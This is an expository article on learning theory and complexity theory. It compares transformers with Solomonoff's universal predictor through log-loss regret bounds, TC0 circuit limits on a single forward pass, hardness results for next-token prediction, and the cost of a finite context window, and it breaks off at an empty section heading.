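# Computational limits that separate transformers from universal sequence predictors

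## What does a universal predictor compute, and what does a transformer compute?

Sequence prediction is the task of assigning a probability to each possible next symbol of a sequence, given the symbols so far. The sequence can be weather records, DNA or English prose, as long as it is written in a finite alphabet. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, described an ideal predictor that averages over every computer program that could have produced the data. It has extremely strong guarantees, but no computer can run it. The transformer, a neural-network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, underlies today's large language models. It runs on ordinary hardware and does a limited amount of arithmetic before each prediction. Since both predictors assign probabilities to the next symbol based on the earlier ones, we can score them on the same scale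 and ask how much the transformer's limits worsen its predictions.

### Scoring a predictor

Log loss measures prediction error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.9 gives about 0.15 bits, and 0.1 gives about 3.3 bits. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so their losses add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

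If a source prints 1 forever, a predictor that always gives 1 a probability of 1 loses nothing. A predictor that treats every symbol as a fair coin flip loses 1,023 bits over the first 1,023 symbols. After seeing s ones among n symbols, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next 1 a probability of (s+1)/(n+2). The probability it assigns to a whole run of n ones is therefore 1/(n+1), so it loses 10 bits over the first 1,023 symbols. A predictor's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of a comparison predictor. Laplace's regret against the first predictor is therefore 10 bits after 1,023 symbols, and it keeps growing slowly without bound.

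*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses a repair that puts half of the initial belief on the hypothesis "every symbol is 1" and leaves the other half with Laplace's rule. The mixture gives n ones a probability of ½(1 + 1/(n+1)), which is always above 1/2, so its total loss stays below 1 bit however long the run.

The repair works for any countable list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis ν gets a positive weight $w_\nu$, with the weights summing to at most one, and the predictor uses the weighted average $\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$. No term in the sum is negative, so if μ is the true source, $\xi(x)$ is at least $w_\mu\,\mu(x)$. Taking logarithms shows that the regret against μ is at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ bits. A predictor is universal for a class of sources if its total excess loss stays bounded on every source in the class. This leaves the choice of class and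 weights. For the class, Solomonoff chose everything computable, the largest class that seemed to make sense.

### From programs to a prior

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, is a simple model of a computer. A head moves along an unlimited tape one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes and where it moves. According to the Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out any fixed procedure that a person could follow. A universal Turing machine can read a description of any other Turing machine, followed by that machine's input, and simulate it exactly. The description and input together are a program.

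For prediction it helps to use a monotone machine, the kind that Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, work with. It reads its input in one direction, writes its output in one direction without ever revising a symbol, and does its scratch work on separate tapes. Now let coin flips supply the input. Solomonoff's prior, M, is the probability that a universal machine fed random bits prints a string beginning with the observed data x:

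$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}$$

The sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. The length of p in bits is |p|, so $2^{-|p|}$ is the chance of producing exactly p by flipping a fair coin for each bit. To avoid double counting, the sum includes only minimal programs, which no longer print x if bits are cut off the end. The predicted probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x).

Suppose a 30-bit program prints 010101… forever. It contributes $2^{-30}$ to the probability of every prefix of that sequence. A program that spells out the first thousand symbols one by one needs about a thousand bits, so it contributes about $2^{-1000}$. After a thousand symbols of data, the short program outweighs the literal one by a factor of about $2^{970}$, and programs that printed a wrong symbol contribute nothing.

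The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of its shortest program. M(x) is an average over explanations of x, and no constant factor covers the gap between M(x) and the shortest program's contribution. Filan and colleagues recall that Gács showed this in 1983, disproving a version of the claim that $2^{-K(x)}$ can replace M(x). The replacement is fine as an intuition, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* uses it informally on the ground that the shortest program dominates the sum.

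### The error bound

Let μ be any computable source, possibly random, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Bounding M's regret requires a program that turns coin flips into samples from μ. Filan and colleagues construct such a program for efficiently computable sources, and an older theorem covers the other computable sources.

Their machine reads its input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and it assigns each output string an interval whose width equals that string's probability. If a source prints 1 with probability 3/4, numbers below 1/4 stand for 0 and the rest stand for 1. An input that starts with 1 is at least 1/2, so the machine prints 1. The machine also prints 1 if the input starts with 01, which puts the number between 1/4 and 1/2, and it prints 0 if the input starts with 00. Random input therefore produces a 1 with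 probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, the same as the source. The machine divides the chosen interval again for each later symbol.

Feed coin flips to the universal machine. With probability about $2^{-K(\mu)}$ they happen to spell out the description of this sampler, after which the universal machine behaves as the sampler and prints x with probability μ(x). So, up to a constant factor that depends on the universal machine and not on the data,

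$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x), \qquad\text{hence}\qquad -\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu).$$

The left-hand inequality is called dominance. The right-hand inequality means that M's total loss is at most about K(μ) bits higher than that of a predictor that uses the true source's probabilities. This bound holds for every sequence the source could produce, and therefore on average, and it doesn't depend on the sequence's length. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe, M's average excess loss over a million symbols is at most about 0.001 bits per symbol.

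The probabilities M gives to 0 and 1 as the next bit can sum to less than one, because some programs print x and then print nothing more. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, point out that rescaling these probabilities to sum to one only raises M, so the guarantee still holds.

Similar bounds hold for other measures of error. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff's first error estimate bounds the total expected squared distance between M's probabilities and the true ones by the complexity of the source. For a deterministic source, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states that the number of errors is on the order of K.

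The bound limits only M's excess loss over an informed predictor, so M still loses about a bit per symbol on fair coin flips. The bound is also weak on short data. Guessing 50/50 on binary symbols loses n bits after n symbols, so a bound of K bits guarantees nothing better until n exceeds K. K also depends on the choice of universal machine. Its values on any two such machines differ by at most the length of an interpreter, but for any string, however complicated, someone could design a universal machine that gives it a complexity of 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* responds with a "soft assumption" that the machine is natural, but concedes that "natural" has no rigorous definition.

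Running time is absent from the formula too. A 200-bit program that grinds away for a billion years before each symbol carries the same weight as a 200-bit program that answers at once. (Speed priors, which lower a program's weight as its running time grows, change exactly this.)

### Why no machine computes M

One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total never decreases, and it converges to M(x). But in general, no one can tell how far the total still is from M(x), because a program that hasn't finished printing x after a trillion steps may finish on the next step or never.

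Leike and Hutter give a short proof that no machine can compute M. If one could, a second machine could use it to generate a sequence, printing 0 whenever M gives 1 a probability above 1/2 and printing 1 otherwise. M would give each printed symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so it would give the first t symbols a probability of at most $2^{-t}$, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But the sequence would be computable, so dominance would keep that probability above a fixed positive number, which is a contradiction.

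M's predictions are even harder to compute than M itself. Each prediction is a ratio of two quantities that we can approximate only through rising lower bounds, so the estimate can rise and fall as it converges. Leike and Hutter prove that the ratio itself cannot be approximated from below.

The recipe for the spiteful sequence also works against any computable predictor. It produces a computable sequence on which that predictor loses at least 1 bit per symbol forever, while an informed predictor loses nothing. So no program, transformer or otherwise, can be universal for all computable sources. Because this limit applies to every program, learning about transformers in particular requires looking at how they use their computation.

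### What a transformer computes

A decoder-only transformer, the kind that became central to language modelling, is a function that takes a window of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. One evaluation of the function is called a forward pass.

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out the steps. The model first looks up a list of numbers, the embedding, for each token and combines it with information about the token's position. Then comes attention. From the vector at each position, learned matrices produce a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at position i with the key at position j through a scaled dot product,

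$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the two vectors. It does this for position i itself and all earlier positions, never later ones. An exponential rule called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12), and the output of attention is the average of the values under those weights. A layer does this several times over with different matrices. GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, represents each token by 12,288 numbers and has 96 of these attention heads in every layer, each with queries, keys and values 128 numbers long.

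Attention moves information between positions. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, and the layer adds its results to the existing vectors. After the last layer, an output step converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A transformer holds information in its weights, which are the numbers in its matrices, and in its context window. Training adjusts the weights to lower log loss on a large body of text, and in an ordinary deployment they stay fixed afterward. The window holds whatever the current user, document or task has supplied, and it changes with every token. A model can still pick up a new pattern from examples in its window without changing its weights. M has no such division between weights and window. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff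 Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) suggests that a fair comparison might count the entire training corpus as part of the data M has already seen.

### Three limits

The depth of a forward pass is fixed. Within a layer the model treats all positions side by side, but a step that needs the result of another step has to wait for a later layer, and the number of layers is the same for an easy token as for a hard one. (The complexity class TC0, the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with majority-vote gates can solve, gives this idea an exact form.)

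The size of the network and the length of the window also limit the total arithmetic per token. Consider a sequence whose nth symbol depends on the state of some small program after $2^n$ steps. The sequence has a short description, so M's regret on it is small. A predictor limited to a fixed number of operations per token soon cannot simulate the program for that many steps, and it will fail unless the program happens to have a shortcut.

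Finally, a transformer's context window and numerical precision are finite. The model makes the same prediction for two histories that differ only before the window begins. Chedid calculates the loss when a predictor cannot distinguish two equally likely contexts, one calling for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other for the reverse. Its best prediction is 50/50, which has an average excess loss of about 0.53 bits per prediction, and no later processing can remove that excess. Precision matters for proofs of computing power. Young and Witbrock explain that constructions that emulate a Turing machine in a neural network commonly store its tape in the digits of a single number, so an unlimited tape needs unlimited digits.

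A transformer with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 has about $10^{4700}$ possible full windows, so in principle a lookup table could replace it. But a laptop is also finite and still runs useful programs, so finiteness alone does not rule out useful computation. It does make it necessary to distinguish a fixed system (one transformer with set weights, window and precision, together with the rule that manages its context) from a scaling family, in which window, precision or depth grows with the length of the input. Anyone who claims that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can on inputs of any length, needs to specify which of the two they mean and where the unlimited memory comes from.

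### Expressing, learning and executing

If a transformer fails to continue a sequence that a short program generates, its architecture may have no setting of the weights that implements that program. Mathematicians can answer this question about what the architecture can express without training a model. Alternatively, suitable weights may exist but training may not have found them, either because the data fit more than one rule or because gradient descent settled on a different solution. The model may also have learned the right procedure but make mistakes while carrying it out. If each step independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, a computation of 1,000 steps is correct only about 37 per cent of the time.

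If no weights express a computation, no trained transformer can perform it, but a proof that such weights exist doesn't show that any real model has them. Chedid names this gap between what attention can implement and what a trained transformer acquires as the main limitation of his probabilistic account of attention.

Young and Witbrock, who hypothesised that transformers approximate M, collected older results that show how far a transformer's computation can differ from a universal predictor's. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1992 that recurrent networks can emulate any Turing machine, and that 1,058 neurons are enough to emulate a universal one. Several later papers showed that transformers can also emulate any Turing machine. Results on what transformers learn, however, were less encouraging. Delétang and colleagues trained networks on formal tasks of rising difficulty and found that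 transformers generalised well on the simplest class, which a finite-state machine can solve, but did worse as the tasks required more memory. They suspected that the training method was the cause.

Grau-Moya and colleagues came closer to the ideal by training networks directly on the output of a universal machine. Transformers were often the best of the models they tested on sequences no longer than those in training, but often the worst on longer ones. Young and Witbrock suggest that the poor results on longer sequences may be due to the position code rather than a failure to execute long computations. The transformer used a fixed code for each position and had not been trained on the codes for positions beyond 256, so it may have been unable to distinguish those positions. A relative position code might have fixed this.

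## What can a transformer compute in a single forward pass?

The experiments on formal tasks and long sequences tested what transformers learn in training. There are also proofs about a single forward pass that hold for every possible setting of the weights. These proofs depend less on how much arithmetic the model does than on how many steps it can do one after another.

### Work per token

Most of a transformer's parameters are entries in matrices, and the model uses each entry once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass therefore takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 350 billion for GPT-3.

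Attention adds work that grows with the window. In GPT-3, where queries, keys and values are 128 numbers long, scoring one earlier position takes 128 multiplications and about as many additions, and adding that position's value to the average takes the same again. That makes about 512 operations for each head. With 96 heads in each of 96 layers, every token in the window adds at most 4.7 million operations. A full window of 2,048 tokens adds about 10 billion, less than 3 per cent of the rest. At around 74,000 tokens the two costs would be equal. (This assumes that the system stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and doesn't recompute them.)

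These numbers are a poor guide to what the model can compute, because it does most of the operations in parallel and only the layers run in sequence. Circuit complexity, the branch of theory that measures computations by their size and depth, is well suited to such a model.

### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Each gate computes one bit from the bits wired into it, and the last gate gives the answer. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling inputs of every length takes a circuit family, with one circuit $C_n$ for each length n.

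TC0 consists of the problems that a circuit family can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. The depth is the same for every input length n, and the number of gates may grow like n² or n⁵ but not like $2^n$. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and a gate may take any number of inputs. A majority gate padded with suitable constant inputs tests whether at least k of its other inputs are 1. Negating the test for at least k + 1 ones gives a test for at most k.

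For example, a circuit of this kind can determine whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones. For each odd k, one majority gate tests for at least k ones, and a second, followed by a NOT gate, tests for at most k. An AND gate combines these two results, and a final OR gate combines the results for all odd k. The longest path runs through four gates (majority, NOT, AND, OR), so the circuit has depth four for every n. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0, which provably cannot compute the majority of n bits.

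So far, the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated. A family could have the right answer for each n built in, which would let it decide problems that no algorithm can, such as whether the nth Turing machine halts. Uniformity rules this out by requiring that a single Turing machine, with working memory proportional to log n, can print $C_n$ when given n.

### From layers to gates

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a uniform TC0 circuit family can simulate any transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means that the vector at each position has at most c log₂ n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, and 20 bits are enough to identify a position in the input but far too few to store the whole input in one vector.

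The proof uses a lookup table, which is possible because a function of c log₂ n bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs. After a layer of NOT gates, the circuit has one AND gate for each possible input, which outputs 1 only on that input, and then one OR gate for each output bit. This circuit has depth three and polynomial size for any such function, so the proof holds however the feed-forward network computes its output.

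The simulation first uses such a table to compute the embedding of every token, which takes depth 3. Within a layer, tables compute the attention weight for every pair of positions at once, before normalisation (depth 3). For each position, the circuit then adds up the n weights to find the number to divide by. A table can't do this, because n numbers of c log₂ n bits are far too long an input, and this is where the majority gates come in. They add n such numbers in some constant depth $d_\oplus$. More tables multiply each vector by its normalised weight (depth 3), a second addition sums the results (depth $d_\oplus$), and a last set of tables combines the heads and applies the feed-forward network (depth 3). For a transformer with d layers, the whole circuit has depth

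$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d.$$

This formula does not include the input length n, so the depth stays the same for longer inputs. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the depth.

The family is uniform because a machine that prints the circuit needs to track only the current layer, the position and a row of the table, each of which takes memory proportional to log n. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal later tightened the result to a more regular kind of family, in which one can answer any question about a single gate in time proportional to log n.

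Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the transformer's ability to process all positions at the same time, which is also what makes it efficient to train. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will face similar limits. They also mention that the restriction might help learning by narrowing the set of rules a model can pick up, though they have no evidence for this.

TC0 circuits can still multiply and divide long integers, and can even multiply n long integers together. Merrill and Sabharwal also construct a transformer that correctly evaluates any TC0 circuit written out in its input. Chiang (2024) points out in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* that a transformer can check whether the brackets match in a Boolean formula built from the constants 0 and 1, such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). Deciding whether the same formula is true is probably beyond a single pass.

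### What changes with attention and precision

The earlier bound assumed logarithmic precision, so transformers with more precise arithmetic might still have computed functions outside TC0. Chiang ruled out most of this possibility by proving the same bound for softmax attention with a number of bits polynomial in n.

The lookup table no longer works, since n bits have $2^n$ possible values. Chiang instead does the arithmetic with operations that earlier researchers had shown to be in TC0: adding, multiplying and dividing long integers, and multiplying many of them together. Softmax also needs exponentials. To compute $e^x$, the circuit writes x as k log 2 + r with r between 0 and log 2, sums the first terms of the power series for $e^r$, and multiplies by $2^k$. The number of terms grows in proportion to the number of bits, and the circuit can compute them all in parallel. It computes the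 square roots for layer normalisation in a similar way.

Adding n floating-point numbers takes more care, because their magnitudes may differ enormously. Chiang sorts them into blocks of similar magnitude and adds up each block exactly. The gaps between blocks are so wide that the largest block sum determines the result, apart from rounding, which may depend on the sign of the next largest. A transformer performs a constant number of these operations in sequence, and a constant number of TC0 computations in sequence is still in TC0.

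Chiang states a second version of the upper bound that avoids the details of rounding. TC0 circuits can reproduce the output of an exact softmax transformer to within an error of $2^{-n^k}$ for any fixed k. The bound therefore covers every such transformer except those whose decisions depend on even smaller differences. Chiang concedes that this precision is far beyond what is practical, but it makes the upper bound stronger.

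*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) collects the known results on how precision and the distribution of attention affect which languages a transformer can recognise. With a constant number of bits, softmax transformers recognise only languages in AC0. An even average over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which a fixed number of bits cannot represent when n is large. If each head may attend only to the single position with the highest score, the transformer stays within AC0 even with unlimited rational precision, and it cannot recognise some AC0 languages. If positions tied for the highest score share the attention equally, the bound at logarithmic precision is TC0 again, because averaging n numbers requires majority gates.

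The bounds for softmax attention are essentially tight. When vector length may grow polynomially with n, transformers with constant precision capture all of AC0, and those with logarithmic precision capture all of TC0. But Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that layer normalisation can change the results drastically, depending on how one models it. The results also depend on the rounding rule. Chiang assumes the model computes a sum exactly and rounds once, whereas other theorists round after every addition. With three significant digits, adding 1 to 1,000 a thousand times gives 2,000 under the first rule and 1,000 under the second.

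All these theorems describe scaling families, in which at least the input length grows without limit. They show that no single set of weights keeps working as the inputs get longer. But a fixed system can receive only finitely many different windows, so no asymptotic theorem rules out any particular prediction it might make.

### A product of permutations

A source uses 120 tokens, one for each permutation of five objects. It repeatedly prints a block of n random permutations followed by their product, the single permutation that results from applying them in order. Every predictor loses about log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits on each random permutation, but a program of a few lines can predict the product with certainty by updating a running product after each token. Because the source has a short description, M's total excess loss stays bounded no matter how many blocks the source prints.

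Computing the product is in NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when every gate has at most two inputs and the depth may grow with log n. A circuit can multiply neighbouring permutations in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand permutations.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the product is also as hard as anything in NC1, by encoding logic as permutations. In his encoding, a permutation a stands for "A is true", the identity (the permutation that moves nothing) stands for "A is false", and b does the same for B. To compute "A AND B", he multiplied a, b, the inverse of a, and the inverse of b. If A is false, the identity replaces both a and its inverse, and b cancels against its own inverse, so the product is the identity. The product is also the identity if B is false. If both are true, a suitable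 choice of a and b gives a product that moves the objects, and it can serve as the input to the next AND. This nesting can continue to any depth with five objects, but with four or fewer it eventually yields only the identity, and the product of n permutations is then within TC0.

A constant-depth circuit family that computes products of permutations of five objects would therefore solve every problem in NC1. Since TC0 lies inside NC1, the two classes would be equal, which few complexity theorists expect. Unless they are equal, no transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can compute the product for all n in a single forward pass.

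That argument concerns the hardest blocks, whereas log loss on this source averages over random ones. But random blocks are as hard as any. To multiply an awkward block $g_1, g_2, \dots, g_n$, draw random permutations $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and replace the block with

$$g_1 r_1,\quad r_1^{-1} g_2 r_2,\quad r_2^{-1} g_3 r_3,\ \dots,\ r_{n-1}^{-1} g_n r_n.$$

The new block is uniformly random, and its product is the old product times $r_n$, so multiplying by the inverse of $r_n$ recovers the old product. A predictor that is right on 90 per cent of random blocks could therefore be used to compute the product of every block, by taking a vote over repeated draws, and the procedure has constant depth. A predictor with an average loss below 0.1 bits on the product would be this accurate, because it would give the right answer a probability above 1/2 in more than 90 per cent of blocks. So if even non-uniform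 TC0 families cannot solve everything in NC1, the transformer's average loss is at least 0.1 bits for infinitely many n. On a source that prints blocks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, its total excess loss then grows without bound, so it is not universal for any class that contains this source.

The pairing method needs about one layer per round, because a layer can fetch the partial product from the right distance back and its feed-forward network can combine two permutations through a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. In principle, twenty layers are enough for a million permutations, and a 96-layer model has more than enough for any context window now in use. Depth that grows with log n removes this particular limit. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a deep model would fail on a few hundred permutations. Such a failure would suggest a problem with training, width or execution.

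If the source also prints the running product after every permutation, the model can predict each new product from the previous product and the latest permutation with one lookup in the same table, for every n. If the source doesn't print the running products, the model can write them out itself. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer with a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation can simulate any finite-state machine using a number of written steps proportional to n.

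Running many short chains of thought in parallel does not replace running one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs in which a starting point connects to exactly one of two targets, and the model has to say which. If the model takes a majority vote over polynomially many chains of thought, each of constant length, its accuracy falls to chance as the graphs grow, provided that TC0 doesn't contain all problems solvable in logarithmic memory. Each short chain can be computed in TC0, and the vote adds only one more majority gate, so the whole procedure stays in TC0.

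### Which separations are proved

Write L for the problems that a machine can solve with working memory proportional to log n, P for those it can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE for those it can solve with polynomial memory. For uniform circuit families,

$$\mathsf{AC^0} \subsetneq \mathsf{TC^0} \subseteq \mathsf{NC^1} \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{P} \subseteq \mathsf{PSPACE}.$$

The majority function shows that the first inclusion is strict. By the space hierarchy theorem, more memory allows a machine to solve more problems, so L is strictly smaller than PSPACE. Uniform TC0 is therefore strictly smaller than PSPACE too, which proves, without any unproved assumption, that a forward pass cannot solve some problems in PSPACE. But no one knows which of the inclusions between TC0 and PSPACE are strict. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 might even equal P.

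NP, the class of problems whose solutions one can check in polynomial time, lies between P and PSPACE. A log-precision forward pass cannot solve any task below for large enough inputs if the statement to the right of that task holds.

| Task | What the limit rests on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a formula with "for all" and "there exists" is true | L ≠ PSPACE | Proved |
| Compute the permanent of a matrix | Permanent not in uniform TC0 | Proved |
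| Multiply n permutations of five objects | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Conjectured |
| Decide whether two points in an undirected graph are connected | TC0 ≠ L | Conjectured |
| Decide whether a grammar supplied in the input generates a given string | TC0 ≠ P | Conjectured |
| Decide whether some assignment makes a Boolean formula true | TC0 ≠ NP | Conjectured |

The permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones counts the ways to pick a single 1 from each row so that no two picks share a column. Merrill and Sabharwal at first listed only a conditional result that transformers cannot compute it in a single forward pass, because Allender's 1999 proof covers only the more regular kind of circuit family. Later work by Merrill, Sabharwal and Chiang showed that transformers belong to that kind, so the result is now unconditional. The tasks proved to be beyond a single pass are unlike ordinary text, and the limits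 on tasks closer to everyday reasoning all depend on conjectures.

### Easy strings with hard next symbols

A deeper network can escape the TC0 bound, but *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech et al., 2021) describes a limit that applies at any depth. It covers every model that computes each next-symbol probability in polynomial time, including one that first writes out polynomially many reasoning steps.

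A source can print a Boolean formula followed by an assignment of its variables that makes it true. For example, it might print (A₁ OR NOT A₂ OR A₃) AND (A₁ OR NOT A₄) and then 1101, which sets A₃ to false and the other variables to true. Scoring a complete string is easy, because one only has to check that the assignment works, and the weight of a valid string depends only on its length. But to predict the first bit after the formula, a model has to know whether any satisfying assignment begins with 1.

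Deciding whether the next bit can be 1 is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary formula φ has a satisfying assignment. Given φ, we can build a new formula with one extra variable at the front. The new formula is true only when the extra variable is 1 and the others satisfy φ, or when all the variables are 0. It always has a satisfying assignment, so the source can print it. But the probability that the next bit is 1 is above zero only if φ is satisfiable. A model that computed these probabilities in polynomial time would therefore solve an NP-complete problem, meaning a problem in NP to which every other problem in NP reduces.

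Larger models and more training do not help much. Lin and colleagues allow the parameters to be chosen in any way, even one that no algorithm could match, as long as their number grows only polynomially with the length of the string. They assume that NP problems remain hard even with such help. Allowing approximate probabilities doesn't help either. They construct a similar source on which no such model, even one that uses random numbers, gets all the non-zero probabilities right to within a constant factor.

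Other kinds of model avoid the problem, but each has a drawback. An energy-based model scores whole strings but can't be sampled efficiently, a model with hidden variables can't score strings efficiently, and a lookup table needs exponentially many parameters. Lin and colleagues also trained a hybrid, which multiplies an ordinary language model's probability for a string by a learned score for the whole string. It predicted text slightly but significantly better in every setting they tried, across two architectures and three datasets. The gain is consistent with their argument, but it might also come simply from adding another network.

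*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that a source can be hard to predict even when it is easy to sample, a property the formula source is not guaranteed to have. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Some sources can then be sampled efficiently and compressed perfectly, but every efficient next-token predictor has an excess loss on them at least proportional to the length of the output.

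An efficient predictor can lose more bits on a string than a compressor needs to store it, because the predictor must take the symbols in order. One-way functions let cryptographers build generators that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. Suppose a source draws a seed of 1,000 bits, prints the 2,000 bits that the generator makes from it, and then prints the seed. A compressor can store only the seed and rebuild everything from it, so the full string carries only 1,000 bits of information. An efficient predictor reads from left to right, so it must predict the 2,000 bits before it sees the seed. It loses about one bit on each, at least 1,000 bits more than necessary in total.

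## What does a finite context window cost a predictor?

The context window limits which tokens a model reads, whereas depth limits what it can compute from them. No amount of computation recovers a fact that appears only before the window. Depending on the source, a predictor can lose less than a millionth of a bit per symbol this way, or a full bit on every binary symbol.

### A frozen model is a Markov chain

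In a Markov chain of order k, the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols. A transformer with fixed weights that reads only the last k tokens meets this definition. Its order can be lower than k if it ignores the oldest tokens, but not higher.

The argument depends on two details of the deployment. First, the model has to number positions from the start of the window, because an absolute position would amount to a counter with unlimited digits. Second, the system has to compute everything from the k tokens alone. If it reuses keys and values computed while older tokens were still in the window, information can reach back one extra window per layer, and a model with d layers has an order of up to about d × k, which is still finite.

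*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) treats each possible content of the window as one state. Each new token is added to the window and, once the window is full, replaces the oldest one, so a state can lead directly to only as many others as there are tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-3, with about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, has roughly $10^{9628}$ full windows and $10^{9632}$ possible transitions, but its training data contained about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens. For a model with a vocabulary of 200,000 and a window of a million tokens, the number of states has 5.3 million digits.

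No one could fill in such a table by counting, so a useful model has to treat many windows alike. The Markov description leaves out how it does this, but Zekri and colleagues use the description to prove that a model which keeps extending its own output approaches a single long-run distribution over windows, whatever the prompt was. In a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, this took about 300 steps at the ordinary sampling temperature. Doubling the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, reduced this to 30 steps.

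The guaranteed speed at which a prompt's influence fades depends on ε, the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in k steps. In GPT-3, the probabilities from any starting window are spread over $10^{9628}$ destinations and sum to one, so ε is at most $10^{-9628}$. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a real model to lose all trace of its prompt within any practical time.

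### The cost per symbol

Suppose a predictor knows the source perfectly but sees only the last k symbols. Its expected log loss is the conditional entropy H of the next symbol given those k symbols. A predictor that also sees everything earlier has a lower or equal loss, and the difference is

$$c_k = H(X_t \mid \text{last } k) - H(X_t \mid \text{whole past}) = I(X_t\,;\,\text{older past} \mid \text{last } k).$$

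The right-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It measures how many bits of information about the next symbol the older symbols would add, on average, to those already in the window. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) uses the same split for trained models. A model's excess loss is $c_k$ plus a second term for the distance between the model and the best predictor with that window, and better training can shrink only the second term.

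A source can have a very short description and still give $c_k$ above zero for every k. Suppose a source repeatedly flips a fair coin, printing 0 for tails and 11 for heads. A predictor that can see the most recent 0 can tell whether a pair of ones is half finished, in which case the next symbol is certainly 1. If the window contains only ones, the predictor can't tell. For even k, a fraction $2^{-k/2}$ of windows contain only ones, and each of these raises the expected loss on the next symbol by about a quarter of a bit. *Many Roads to Synchrony* (2010) defines Markov order as the number of past symbols one must remember to predict as well as from the infinite past, and for this source that number is infinite.

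With a window of 40, the predictor's excess loss is about 0.00000024 bits per symbol, or one bit every four million symbols. A machine with two states has no excess loss. The windowed predictor's excess would take a long time to notice in its output, but the total grows without bound, so the predictor is not universal for any class that contains this source.

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, give a general bound. Let I be the mutual information between the entire past and the entire future, and consider the next ℓ symbols one at a time. The past contributes $c_0$ bits about the first. It contributes a further $c_1$ about the second, since one symbol of the new stretch is by then visible, and so on. These contributions cannot add up to more than I. In a source whose statistics don't change over time, a longer window never raises the cost, so the last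 of the ℓ terms is the smallest and is at most I/ℓ. Hence

$$c_\ell \le I/\ell.$$

In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state moves at random among n values, and each printed symbol depends on the current state. The past affects the future only through that state, so I is at most log₂ n. With 1,024 states, I is at most 10 bits, so limiting the predictor to a window of 1,000 symbols adds at most 0.01 bits of loss per symbol. This bound holds no matter how long ago the state was set. Sharan and colleagues also show that it is tight up to a constant factor for some hidden Markov models.

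Learning this windowed predictor by counting takes an amount of data exponential in the window length. Sharan and colleagues prove that, if a conjecture about the hardness of certain constraint problems holds, no efficient algorithm can avoid this kind of exponential growth for all hidden Markov models.

The bound is also uninformative when I is infinite, which can happen even with a coin of unknown bias. Every flip, however old, adds a little information about the bias. A predictor that applies Laplace's rule to only the last k flips loses about 0.72/k bits per flip more than a predictor that knows the bias, and this excess never shrinks. With k = 1,000, the excess totals about 720 bits over a million flips, compared with about 10 bits when Laplace's rule is applied to the whole history.

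### A sequence that defeats every fixed window

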